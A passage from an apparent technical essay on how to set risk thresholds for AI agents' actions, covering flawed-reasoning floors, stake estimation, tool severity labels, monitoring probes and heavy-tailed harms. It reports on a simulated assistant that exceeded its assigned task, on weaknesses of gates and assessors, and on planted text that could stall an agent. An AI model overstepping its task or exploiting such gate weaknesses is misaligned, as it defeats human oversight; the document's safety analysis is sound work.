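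The IEC 61508 committee appears to have accepted this limit without resolving it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also consider testing insufficient on its own in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*.

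Extremely reliable systems do exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But people learned that the switches were this reliable by running very many copies, and a company can't wait for that kind of record before its agent first deletes something.

### The floor set by mistaken assumptions

Suppose the agent calculates a one-in-a-billion chance that some program still uses the database. The figure is right only if the reasoning behind it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters by splitting the probability of harm into two parts:

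P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm if flawed)

"Sound" and "flawed" refer to the reasoning. In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Refining the report's calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the overall risk.

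The same applies to a gate. If its reasoning has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, its certificate can be false with a probability of up to about 0.1% + δ. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% reduces this bound from 5.1% to 0.2%. Lowering δ further, to one in a billion, only halves the bound to about 0.1%, however much evidence the agent collects. The failure probability stated for a gate therefore can't justifiably be lower than the probability that its reasoning is flawed.

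Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the underlying theory, the model and the calculation. For the deletion, the theory might be that every program using a database leaves a trace in the log. The model might leave out a backup job, and the calculation might contain a bug. Their example of a flawed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers understood the physics but ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

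Few studies have directly measured how often careful reasoning fails, and their results don't suggest that the failure rate can get very low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws are probably more common than that. Hospital staff, who know that mistakes can kill, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

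In the safety analysis for the RHIC, an American particle collider, physicists calculated that the probability of the collider creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. After the collider had run for five years, others found a gap in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. A corrected analysis put the risk lower still, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was true despite the flaw, but the people who approved the collider couldn't have known that.

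Some experts quote far smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to show that the actual risk is that small.

When the calculated risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than calculated.

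*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same arithmetic to certified systems. Suppose a regulator is 99% confident that a new aircraft's probability of catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight, and certain that it is at most one in 1,000. The regulator can then bound the risk of the next flight at about one in 100,000. This bound is tighter than ε + δ, which assumed that harm was certain whenever the certificate was wrong. Nearly all of the risk comes from the 1% doubt (δ), so tightening the one-in-a-billion limit (ε) would barely reduce it.

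The floor also removes the absurd result from δ = c/H that the company should risk €50 billion for a gain of €50, which assumed that the agent's checks had no mistake in common. If they share an assumption that fails with probability a, and harm is certain when it does, the action is worth taking only if

B ≥ c(1 + ln(H/c)) + aH

If c is €2 and a is 0.001, the company should risk a loss of at most about €29,000 for €50. The email is still worth sending, with €20,000 at stake, but the deletion is not worth doing, because the shared assumption alone adds an expected loss of €5,000. Further checks that rely on the same assumption can't reduce this amount.

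### When the true theory may be missing

The harm bound from Bengio and colleagues holds only if the agent's prior gives some weight to the true theory, a condition known as realizability. If the prior leaves out the true theory, no choice of δ or α can restore the guarantee.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft essay on this bound, argues that nobody can check the condition independently. To confirm it, a developer would have to show that one of the agent's theories describes the world correctly in every respect that matters for harm. Anyone who could show that would already have solved most of the problem the bound was meant to solve. The essay accepts that the theorem is correct and that Bengio and colleagues state the condition openly, but objects that the bound gives no protection, not even a weaker form, when the condition fails.

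If r is the probability that the true theory is missing, the harm bound can fail with probability up to about δ + r. With r at 1%, cutting δ from 5% to 0.00004% lowers this limit from 6% to about 1%, and further cuts to δ make almost no difference.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. When the data are independent draws from one source, the agent's belief will in practice settle on the theories whose predictions are most accurate, even if none is exactly right. But a theory can predict everyday data well and still be wrong about harm. For example, a theory that leaves out the December payroll program will be accurate for eleven months. Bengio and colleagues also hope to develop bounds that need only partial explanations of what might go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

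The criticism is strongest for agents that work in open-ended settings. In the exploding bandit experiment, the true theory was certain to be among the 1,024 candidates because the experimenters had built the world that way. A company can sometimes do something similar by making every program reach the database through one gateway that admits only programs on a register. The agent then no longer has to imagine unknown users of the database. Someone could still misconfigure the gateway, but engineers can inspect it much more easily than an agent's theories of the world.

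### Acting when the floor is too high

An agent can lower the floor with evidence that doesn't share the same assumptions. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN for arguing this way, with each later argument covering cases in which the earlier ones fail. The study first argued that any tiny black holes the collider produced would evaporate. In case that was wrong, it argued that stable black holes would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes too, and the Earth has survived them. Finally, the study showed that if stable, neutral black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

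If two lines of evidence each fail with probability 0.001 and are independent, both fail in one case in a million. By the formula above, the deletion is worth its €50 if the remaining probability of failure is below about 1 in 270,000, so two such lines would be enough. But suppose one in twenty of each line's failures has a cause that defeats both, such as a contractor's program that appears in neither the code nor the log. Both lines then fail in about one case in 20,000, and the agent should leave the database alone.

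Experience with software suggests that shared causes of failure are common. Some engineers have several teams write the same program separately, then use the output that most versions agree on. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs and run once per second. The combined system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in a given hour if the failures are independent, but that chance could be as high as 1% if they are not. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team's program gets wrong is likely to be one that another's gets wrong too, even if the teams never spoke to each other. Two AI models that check the same deletion could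 easily make the same mistake for this reason.

A weaker claim can also help if it holds when the main one fails. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who claims a risk of one in 10 million, but could defend one in 10,000 on other grounds if that claim were wrong. The first claim is never certain, and the second limits the damage if the first is wrong. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) finds that even modest fallback claims improve the bounds for a system's early operation. For the company, a tested backup could support such a claim.

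Safe use also reduces the doubt, but slowly. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a system that meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 with 80% confidence must operate 1,000 times without an accident before the overall bound falls to 1 in 10,000. Regulators already apply this idea by introducing new systems in small numbers and monitoring them closely. The company could collect similar evidence without risking a database by having the agent propose deletions for staff to check.

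Designers can often avoid relying on a tiny probability. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because too many factors affect an evacuation to determine the probability of failure. It requires particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) also set out a fail-safe principle that no single failure should prevent safe flight and landing. A company follows the same principle if it has the agent disconnect a database for a month before erasing it. With a 0.1% chance of flawed reasoning and a 1% chance that nobody notices the mistake in time, the expected permanent loss falls from €5,000 to €50. That is still as much as the company gains from the deletion, so it would also want a backup or a more reliable way to notice mistakes.

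When none of these measures is available, the gate should refuse to certify the action, however strong the evidence looks. It should compare the floor with the action's break-even probability, because ε, δ and the floor must all fit within that probability. The value c/H marks only the point at which further checks are no longer worthwhile. With a floor of 0.1%, the email can still pass, since it breaks even at 0.25%. The deletion breaks even at 0.001%, so the agent must leave it to a person or drop it. The person will also make mistakes, but may know about the contractor's program, which the agent's theories leave out.

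A designer who wants the agent to do more has a reason to set the floor too low. Koessler and colleagues worry that fixed risk limits for AI systems would encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and they recommend that such limits inform decisions but not determine them. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. As with any other test, the company would need about 3,000 past certificates, all with assumptions that turned out to be true, to support a floor of 0.1% with 95% confidence. With only 300, it could support a floor no lower than 1%, and the agent would have to refer even the email to a person.

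## Estimating stakes without assuming the answer

So far the agent has had a table of possible losses, but a real agent starts without one. It has to work out what losses an action could cause before it can look up δ, and most ways of doing so depend on something that δ is meant to guard against.

### Three circular arguments

Suppose the agent concludes that a database called "orders-copy" is a spare copy, worth €50 at most. The schedule δ = c/H then allows a 4% chance of error, so one or two checks are enough. If it is actually the live database, δ should have been 0.00004%, and the agent should have run six or seven checks, any of which might have exposed the mistake. The same model estimates the stakes and makes the errors that δ guards against, so a single wrong belief makes the deletion dangerous while making it look unimportant.

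Agents that learn by trial and error have the same difficulty. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on such agents in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They define an exploration risk as an outcome that the agent has barely explored and that is worse than some threshold. But the agent has too little experience of such an outcome to learn how bad it is, so someone else has to say which outcomes are bad. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues accept that this choice is partly subjective.

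A different circular problem arises if the company measures stakes by expected harm, so that an unlikely disaster counts for less than a likely one. The agent needs probabilities to calculate expected harm, but under a rule like Hill's, it must know the stakes before it can choose which set of probabilities to use.

Hill's main version avoids this by using the worst possible outcome, which doesn't require a probability. But almost any action could conceivably end in catastrophe. The file the agent is about to edit might contain the bank account number printed on every invoice, and a typo could send a month's payments to a stranger. The edit then belongs in the same class as the deletion, and so does nearly every other action, which brings back a single strict δ for all actions. Excluding far-fetched disasters means deciding how improbable is too improbable, which again requires probabilities.

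Hill's formal definition does exclude outcomes in "null" states. The decision maker dismisses these states so completely that nothing that happens in them could affect a choice, but few disasters can be dismissed that easily.

### Hill's other measures of stakes

Hill uses the worst outcome to make his theory concrete and doesn't claim it is the best measure. He lists several other measures, each of which has at least one of the same problems.

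| Measure of stakes | Problem |
|---|---|
| Worst outcome of the action | Almost every action has high stakes |
| Difference between the best and worst outcomes | The same, and a larger possible gain also raises the stakes |
| Probability or expected size of a bad outcome, under the smallest set | The agent relies on its best estimate to decide how far to doubt that estimate |
| Probability or expected size of a bad outcome, under the largest set | Almost every action has high stakes if the set is wide enough |
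| Worst outcome of any action on the menu | A harmless action has high stakes whenever a dangerous one is available |

The measures based on probability avoid the circularity between stakes and probabilities because they fix in advance which set to use. The stakes then depend almost entirely on that choice. In the earlier example with four models, deleting the database has no stakes under the smallest set, but the expected harm under the largest set is the full €5 million. Under the largest set, even the edit has enormous stakes if one of the models predicts the disaster with the bank account.

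In his 2018 paper, Hill notes that some decision rules assign stakes to each option separately and others to the choice as a whole. A rule of the second kind, based on the whole menu of options, can take into account that refusing is sometimes dangerous too, as when an agent is asked to email customers a warning about a fire risk. But an agent with dozens of tools nearly always has a disastrous option available. If it can delete the database, a rule based on the menu would require as much confidence for correcting a spelling mistake as for deleting the database.

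Hill's main proofs assume the measure of stakes is given, so they don't show which measure is right. He says a later paper drops this assumption. In practice, a designer still has to choose a measure, and that choice affects the result as much as the choice of δ does.

### Two answers that confirm themselves

The loop between stakes and probabilities can have more than one consistent solution. Suppose an action earns €50 if it goes well and loses €10,000 if it goes wrong. The agent uses a narrow set of models, at the 95% confidence level, for ordinary decisions. The company requires a wider set, at the 99.9% level, whenever the expected harm exceeds €10.

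| Set used to estimate the stakes | Highest probability of harm | Expected harm | Set that the rule then requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0001 | €1 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | €100 | 99.9% |

If the agent starts with the 95% set, it finds that little is at stake and the 95% set is good enough, but if it starts with the 99.9% set, it finds that enough is at stake to require the 99.9% set. The rule gives no basis for choosing between these answers. The action breaks even at a harm probability of about 0.5%, so the agent goes ahead under the first answer and refuses under the second.

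The designer can settle the matter by having the agent always start from the widest set. The agent estimates the stakes with that set, moves to the set those stakes require, and repeats this until the set stops changing. Because the sets are nested, a wider set can't give a lower estimate of the worst-case harm. Any set wider than a self-confirming one therefore gives stakes at least as high, which require a set at least as wide as the self-confirming one. This means the agent never moves to a set narrower than the widest self-confirming set, so it stops there. By the same argument, an agent that starts from the narrowest set stops at the narrowest self-confirming set, the least cautious one.

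An agent that starts with the wide set still moves to the narrow one when the possible loss is small. If the loss were €500, even the 99.9% set would give an expected harm of only €5, so the agent would move to the 95% set and stay there. With these probabilities, the starting set affects the result only for losses between €1,000 and €100,000. The email is in that range, but the edit always gets the narrow set and the deletion always gets the wide one.

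However, the result depends on how wide the widest set is. If it included a model in which harm was certain, every action that could lose more than €10 would require the wide set, and the company would again be measuring stakes by the worst outcome. Someone has to decide in advance which models are too implausible to include even for the most important decisions. The procedure also assumes the €10,000 figure is correct, so it can't help an agent that has mistaken a live database for a spare copy.

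### Labels fixed in advance

A designer can keep the agent's beliefs about a particular database out of the estimate by labelling tools before the agent starts work. Zhang and colleagues do this in the layer they place between an agent and its tools. Each call gets a score from 0 to 1:

consequence = severity of the tool × scope of the call

Any result above 1 counts as 1. The severity comes from a fixed record of whether the tool can change data, what privileges it has, how sensitive its data are and whether it moves money. The scope factor reflects the number of records, the amount of money and how hard the call is to undo. For example, a delete command with a severity of 0.1 might score 0.1 for one record and 1 for a whole table. But the scope factor can also depend on the task's history, including what the agent has observed, so some estimation still happens while the agent works.

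Errors in these scores can lead to more harmful failures. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 7.02% of tasks, each with 20 actions, included a seriously harmful failure. Halving all the consequence estimates raised this to 18.8%, and halving all the estimated probabilities of failure raised it to 16.6%. Even the halved consequence estimates were better than none, since a gate that ranked actions only by their probability of failure had a rate of 25.9% with the same amount of computing. These rates depend on assumptions about how well each safeguard works, which the simulation didn't test.

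A single risk label for a whole tool is often too coarse. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns one of four risk tiers to each call together with its arguments, so a delete command that removes a few selected records can have a lower tier than the same command without a filter. The researchers set the rules for assigning tiers before testing and did not adjust them to improve the results. A team that adjusts its labels until the agent completes more tasks will tend to lower the ones that hinder it.

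With fixed labels, the person who writes the table makes the judgement, often long before anyone knows which database the agent will encounter. The labels also describe severity rather than stakes. The email tool has the same label whether the message is an advertisement or a fire warning, so the gate still needs another source of information about how much harm a refusal would do.

### How well people and models rate severity

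Several recent studies have measured how reliable such labels are. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) labelled 6,108 tools on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical). Three language models rated each tool from its name and description. The researchers kept the rating if all three agreed, took the middle one if they differed by one level, and reviewed the remaining cases themselves.

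A human expert who hadn't seen the labels then rated a random sample of 150 tools. The expert chose the same level for 60% of them and a level within one step for 77.3%. For the other 34 tools, the ratings differed by two levels or more, usually because the description was vague about access to personal, financial or health data. In those cases, the expert gave the stricter rating. The human review of reversibility labels also mostly raised the ratings.

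Good tool descriptions help models agree. Li and colleagues used two collections of tools. Their three models agreed completely on 84.4% of tools in the collection whose descriptions followed a standard format, and on 45.7% in the other, where descriptions were often more abstract.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model describe each tool's possible consequences instead of assigning a single score. The model read the tool's description and recorded what the tool could do, such as send, spend or delete, and whether it handled sensitive data. On 100 tools new to it, the model matched the human labels for the main type of action 90% of the time and for data sensitivity 77.8% of the time. It identified exactly the right set of actions for 69% of the tools. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools,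 so accuracy on ordinary ones may be higher.

The three people who labelled Yan's tools agreed closely with each other, but they too saw only the descriptions and never ran the tools. Their agreement shows that people read a description in the same way, but the tool may still not do what the description says.

People agree less when they judge whole situations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had two people rate the stakes of the same sample of texts from 1 to 10, then divided the scores into high and low. They agreed with each other on 77.6% of texts and with the language model GPT-4o more often, at 86.7%. The researchers had already removed texts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, so agreement would probably be lower across everything an agent might encounter.

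They also found that stakes can depend on facts outside the text. For example, quoting a share price is routine, but a lot may be at stake if a trading company relies on the answer.

A high agreement rate can also hide poor performance on the cases that matter. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested whether a model's internal state can be used to predict the risk tier of its next tool call. For one model, 90.3% of predictions were right across 987 calls. But at least 818 of those calls were low-risk, so a program that labeled every call low-risk would have been right at least about 83% of the time. The predictions were much weaker for medium-risk calls.

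### Order and size

Raters may agree on which of two harms is worse and still be wrong about how bad either one is. *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of safety reasoning for agents that act in the physical world, had two language models rate the severity of hazards from 1 to 10. Their rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. The researchers sorted the hazards into four classes by average score. People then compared 30 pairs of hazards from different classes and agreed with the order in 28. A third language model compared all such pairs and agreed in 84% of them.

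These results are good for ranking hazards, but the schedule δ = c/H requires the size of the harm. Two raters who both underestimated every loss by a factor of 100 would agree perfectly on the order, and the agent using their estimates would accept a failure probability 100 times too high for every action. If the company uses classes instead of a formula, it still has to know roughly how large the losses in each class are.

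The numbers attached to severity classes are often arbitrary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to classify the severity of agents' violations as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These weights are meant for comparing agents, and the paper lists the reliability of the judging model as a limitation. If a company used the same weights to set δ, the strictest value would be only four times smaller than the loosest, even though the losses from the deletion and the edit differ by a factor of 100,000.

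### A separate assessor

A company can also have a different model or a person estimate the stakes of each action. This helps with the first circle, in which a wrong belief about the database also makes the stakes seem lower, but only if the assessor doesn't rely on the agent for facts. An assessor who reads the agent's description of the action as "removing a spare copy" will probably repeat the agent's mistake.

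*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) compared grades from three language models with those from a fixed set of rules for grading an agent's actions. The rules used a table of each tool's effects and a scale from 0 (no harm) to 6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). The models read a log of the agent's actions that didn't mention the table. They gave the same grade as the rules in 86%, 90% and 97% of 188 cases, and when they differed, they were more often too strict than too lenient.

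Half of the cases were harmless, which made high agreement easier. All three models failed to recognise the escalating chains, such as sending a document to an attacker and then deleting the evidence. They graded these at level 4, as if the agent had only sent the document. The data included only three chains, so the failure may not be typical, but it suggests a weakness in assessors that look for the single worst step. The models also graded actions after the fact, whereas a gate must estimate the stakes before the action runs.

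The scale depends heavily on the person who writes it. Level 4, for example, covers any attack whose effect reaches an outsider, whether the information sent out is trivial or confidential. Owiredu-Ashley also points out that the table has to be rebuilt for each setting, because adding text to a file is reversible only on a drive that keeps old versions.

A probe, a small classifier that reads the activity inside the agent's language model, can assess stakes with less compute than a separate model. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions. When they allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes cases, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best separate language model detected 55%. At that setting, an agent relying on either one would treat about half of high-stakes cases as low-stakes. The researchers suggest accepting far more false alarms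 and sending the flagged cases to a model that uses more compute. A probe may also be less independent than a separate model, because it depends on how the agent's own model represents the situation.

### High stakes by default

When the seriousness of an action is unknown, the gate can treat it as serious. In Yan's system, the gate asks the user if the classifier fails, reports low confidence or finds no rule for a tool. Similarly, the reversibility scheme described earlier treats unknown tools as irreversible.

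This protects the company only when the system classifies an action as unknown. Yan notes that a classifier that is confidently wrong will still apply the wrong rule. An agent that mistakes the live database for a spare copy, for example, won't classify the action as unknown. Familiar tools can cause the same problem, because the company may have labelled an export command low-stakes when it could export only a list of office supplies.

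The default also leaves the judgement to the person being asked, who may not judge well. In an experiment by Yan, participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its assigned task. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, the assistant attempted 245 actions outside its task, and 148 went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of those when asked.

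A high default for unknown actions is therefore safer if the gate does more than ask the user a question. For example, it could first run the action on a copy of the data, or send it to someone who knows the system. The default should also last only until staff label the new tool, so that users don't have to answer the same question every day.

### Confidence in the label

Since labels can be wrong, a careful designer might set a separate failure probability for the classification. Let m be the probability that an action labelled as an ordinary edit would really destroy the €5 million database. The gate checks it only to the edit's δ of 4%, so the expected loss from wrong labels could be as high as

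m × 4% × €5 million = m × €200,000

The schedule δ = c/H allows an expected loss of €2 per action. To keep the expected loss from wrong labels to the same amount, the probability of a wrong label, m, must be no more than 1 in 100,000. In general, this limit is the lower loss divided by the higher one, here €50 divided by €5 million.

The most serious class that an action might belong to has to set the standard for how carefully the agent classifies it. The agent can't use the low stakes of an edit to justify a quick classification, because it hasn't yet established that the action is an edit. With this rule, the designer doesn't need another confidence level to decide how carefully to classify.

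Classifying every action from scratch also removes the savings that a looser δ for minor actions was meant to provide. If evidence about the label costs the same as other evidence, reaching 1 in 100,000 costs about €23. Adding the €6 for the edit's own checks gives €29, which is what the deletion's checks cost.

The savings return when one classification covers many actions. If staff establish that a folder contains only harmless documents, and the agent then makes 1,000 edits there, the €23 comes to about two cents per edit. But a wrong label affects all 1,000 edits, and someone has to check that nobody has since added a more important file.

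No rating study comes close to showing that labels are this accurate. Even if the expert had agreed with all 150 of Li and colleagues' sampled labels, the company could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 2%. At 2%, the possible loss from wrong labels would be €4,000 per edit. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 labels with no errors.

Permissions and spending limits are a better basis for a low label because they restrict what an action can do. If the account that the agent uses for editing isn't allowed to delete databases, a mistaken belief about a database can't lead to its deletion. If the bank refuses any payment above €500, the company doesn't have to estimate how likely the agent is to send €50,000. The engineers who configure these limits have to make the judgement instead, but they can test the limits by attempting a forbidden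 action. An edit within the agent's permissions can still do serious damage, so the company would also have to block the agent's access to the file with its bank account number.

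## Setting δ when the severity of harm is uncertain

Even an agent that has labelled an action correctly may not know what a mistake would cost. Suppose it is about to delete an old file that it believes nobody needs. If it is wrong, the company usually loses €1, the cost of recreating the file. But 1 in 100 needed files is the only signed copy of a contract, and losing it costs €1 million. The agent's checks are automatic, so c in the schedule δ = c/H is only €0.01. The agent has to choose one δ even though H could be €1 or €1 million.

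If the company values money in proportion to its amount, the agent should use the expected severity:

E[H] = 0.99 × €1 + 0.01 × €1,000,000 ≈ €10,001

The expected loss from mistakes is then δE[H], and the total cost is smallest at δ = c/E[H], or about one in a million. How widely the harm varies around its average doesn't affect the best δ unless the company counts losses by their squares, as it might if it fears bankruptcy. The agent then needs the average of H², which in this example is 100 times the square of H's average.

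### The likeliest severity and the average δ

| Method | δ | Expected loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected severity (€10,001) | 0.0001% | €0.01 |
| Likeliest severity (€1) | 1% | €100 |
| Average of the δ for each severity | 0.99% | €99 |

Planning for the most likely severity makes δ about 10,000 times too large and saves only nine cents on checks. Averaging the δ values is almost as bad. The contract alone would require a δ of one in 100 million, but it has only 1% of the weight. Since δ can't go below zero, the contract can lower the average by no more than about 1%.

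The averaging mistake always goes in this direction because of Jensen's inequality. If a function's graph curves upwards, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average. The graph of c/H curves upwards, so the average of c/H is larger than c/E[H] whenever the severity is uncertain. Averaging severity classes causes a similar error if each class covers losses ten times those of the class below. Averaging the file's severities on that scale gives about €1.15.

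As when choosing one δ for a whole class of actions, overestimating E[H] costs less than underestimating it, as long as the agent can buy more evidence. A hundredfold overestimate adds less than four cents to the total cost, while a hundredfold underestimate adds about 94 cents.

### Heavy tails

Harm can also vary over many orders of magnitude, and the Pareto distribution is a common model for this. If the minimum harm is 1, the probability that harm exceeds x is x⁻ᵃ, where a is the tail index. A lower tail index makes extreme harms more likely. The expected harm is a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

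| Tail index | Median harm | Expected harm | δ with c = 0.01 | Share of expected harm from harms above 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.0001% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 0.09% | 25% |
| 1.01 | 2.0 | 101 | 0.01% | 87% |
| 1 | 2 | Infinite | 0 | All |

At a tail index of 1, the schedule sets δ to zero. No finite amount of evidence can meet that standard, so the rule forbids every action whose harm has such a tail, even though half of all mistakes would cause harm of less than 2.

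Past incidents are a poor guide to the average of a heavy-tailed loss. With an index of 1.1, only about one incident in 1,000 exceeds 530, but harms above that level make up more than half of the expected harm. A company with 1,000 incidents on record can therefore expect to have seen only about one of these harms, even though they should largely determine its δ. A company would need roughly 600 incidents to distinguish an index of 1.1 from 1.01, and about 40,000 to distinguish 1.01 from 1, even if it knew that its losses followed a Pareto distribution exactly.

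### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Even an ordinary-looking model of losses can imply infinite expected harm. Suppose the company assumes that the logarithm of its losses follows a bell curve. The expected loss would be finite if the company knew the curve's width, but it has to estimate the width from past incidents, and it can't rule out a much wider curve from a finite record. If it starts with a standard prior for the width and averages over the possible widths, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which has a fatter tail. The probability of an extreme logarithm then falls more slowly than the loss grows, so the expected loss is infinite however many incidents the company has recorded.

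Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used this mathematics to ask how much people should give up today for one certain extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less, and a climate catastrophe could leave them with almost nothing. In his "dismal theorem", this amount grows without limit as the worst conceivable catastrophe becomes more extreme. He concluded that economists can't safely cut off the tail of the distribution, though most climate studies did. He estimated very crudely that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C.

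Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. He estimated tail exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5, using falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and a second set of economic disasters. With an exponent of 3, his condition requires a relative risk aversion of at least 4, twice the value Weitzman considered plausible. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but no country in those records suffered anything like the catastrophes Weitzman had in mind.

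Nordhaus also objected to the utility function, which treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10⁻¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the debate and found this criticism the strongest. Other critics had pointed out that people who would pay any price for the first extra unit needn't give up everything they have. Millner agreed, but showed that the problem can return if sacrifices today don't guarantee a better future. He also noted that the fat tail isn't inevitable, because a different standard prior gives a thin one. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular model.

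### Pascal's mugging

A single claim about an enormous harm can cause the same trouble. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people unless he is given five dollars. The number has far more digits than the universe has atoms, but a few symbols can define it. An AI that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses can't assign the threat a low enough probability to offset its size, because a short description can lower the probability far less than it increases the harm.

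*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal for a wallet worth one happy day and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, a net gain of 99, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

The company's agent could encounter such a threat in a document that claims a particular deletion will kill 10³⁰ people. If the agent gives every such claim the same probability, however small, the writer can raise the claimed death toll until δ becomes so strict that the agent can't act. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent could stop its work this way.

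The simplest reply is that larger claims deserve less belief. Pascal makes this point in Bostrom's dialogue when the mugger first offers him money, and Baumann (2009) discusses it in *Counting on numbers*. If the probability of a threat falls faster than its size grows, exaggerating the threat makes it less persuasive. This reply works for the document only if the agent's prior behaves that way, and Yudkowsky's example shows that a prior based on simplicity doesn't. A commenter on his post objected that paying the mugger might be just as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. That helps only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, since even a tiny difference would dominate the calculation.

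Dismissing the mugger as absurd is not enough either, because *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utility calculations, and the two examine how far this would protect him.

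### Limiting how much harm can count

The most direct fix is a cap, which counts every harm above some level as equal to that level. The choice of cap matters more when the tail is heavier. Raising the cap from 1 million to 1 billion increases the expected harm from about 15 to about 22 if the tail index is 1, but from about 2,000 to about 63,000 if the index is 0.5. In the second case, the cap largely determines δ. Weitzman objected to caps in general because they replace infinity with a number that depends on a limit nobody really understands.

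Nordhaus suggested a test that can reveal the problem. For example, planners might decide how far from a fault to build by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then repeat the calculation with 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. They can stop if the safe distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, the answer depends on the tail. A company can run the same test by raising its cap and checking whether δ levels off.

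With a cap, an agent treats a loss at the cap the same as one ten times larger, so it has no reason to avoid making a disaster worse beyond that point. Safety scores for agents can have this flaw too. The score from Rabanser and colleagues multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity, which is capped at 1. A 1% rate of the most serious violations therefore lowers the score as much as a 4% rate of minor ones. However, Rabanser and colleagues exclude this score from their overall reliability average because averaging could hide rare catastrophes.

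Bounded utility replaces the cap with a curve that flattens. Larger harms always count as worse, but each further increase in harm adds less. According to Millner, the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that any unbounded utility function leads to a paradox in which the expected utility of some gamble is infinite. Bounding utility avoids this, but it can make an agent nearly indifferent to differences between very large harms. Suppose the company counts a harm H as H/(1 + H/L), with L at €1 million. A loss of €1 billion then counts as about €999,000 and a loss of €1 trillion as just under €1 million. The agent would rather take a 0.999% risk of losing €1 trillion than a 1% risk of losing €1 billion.

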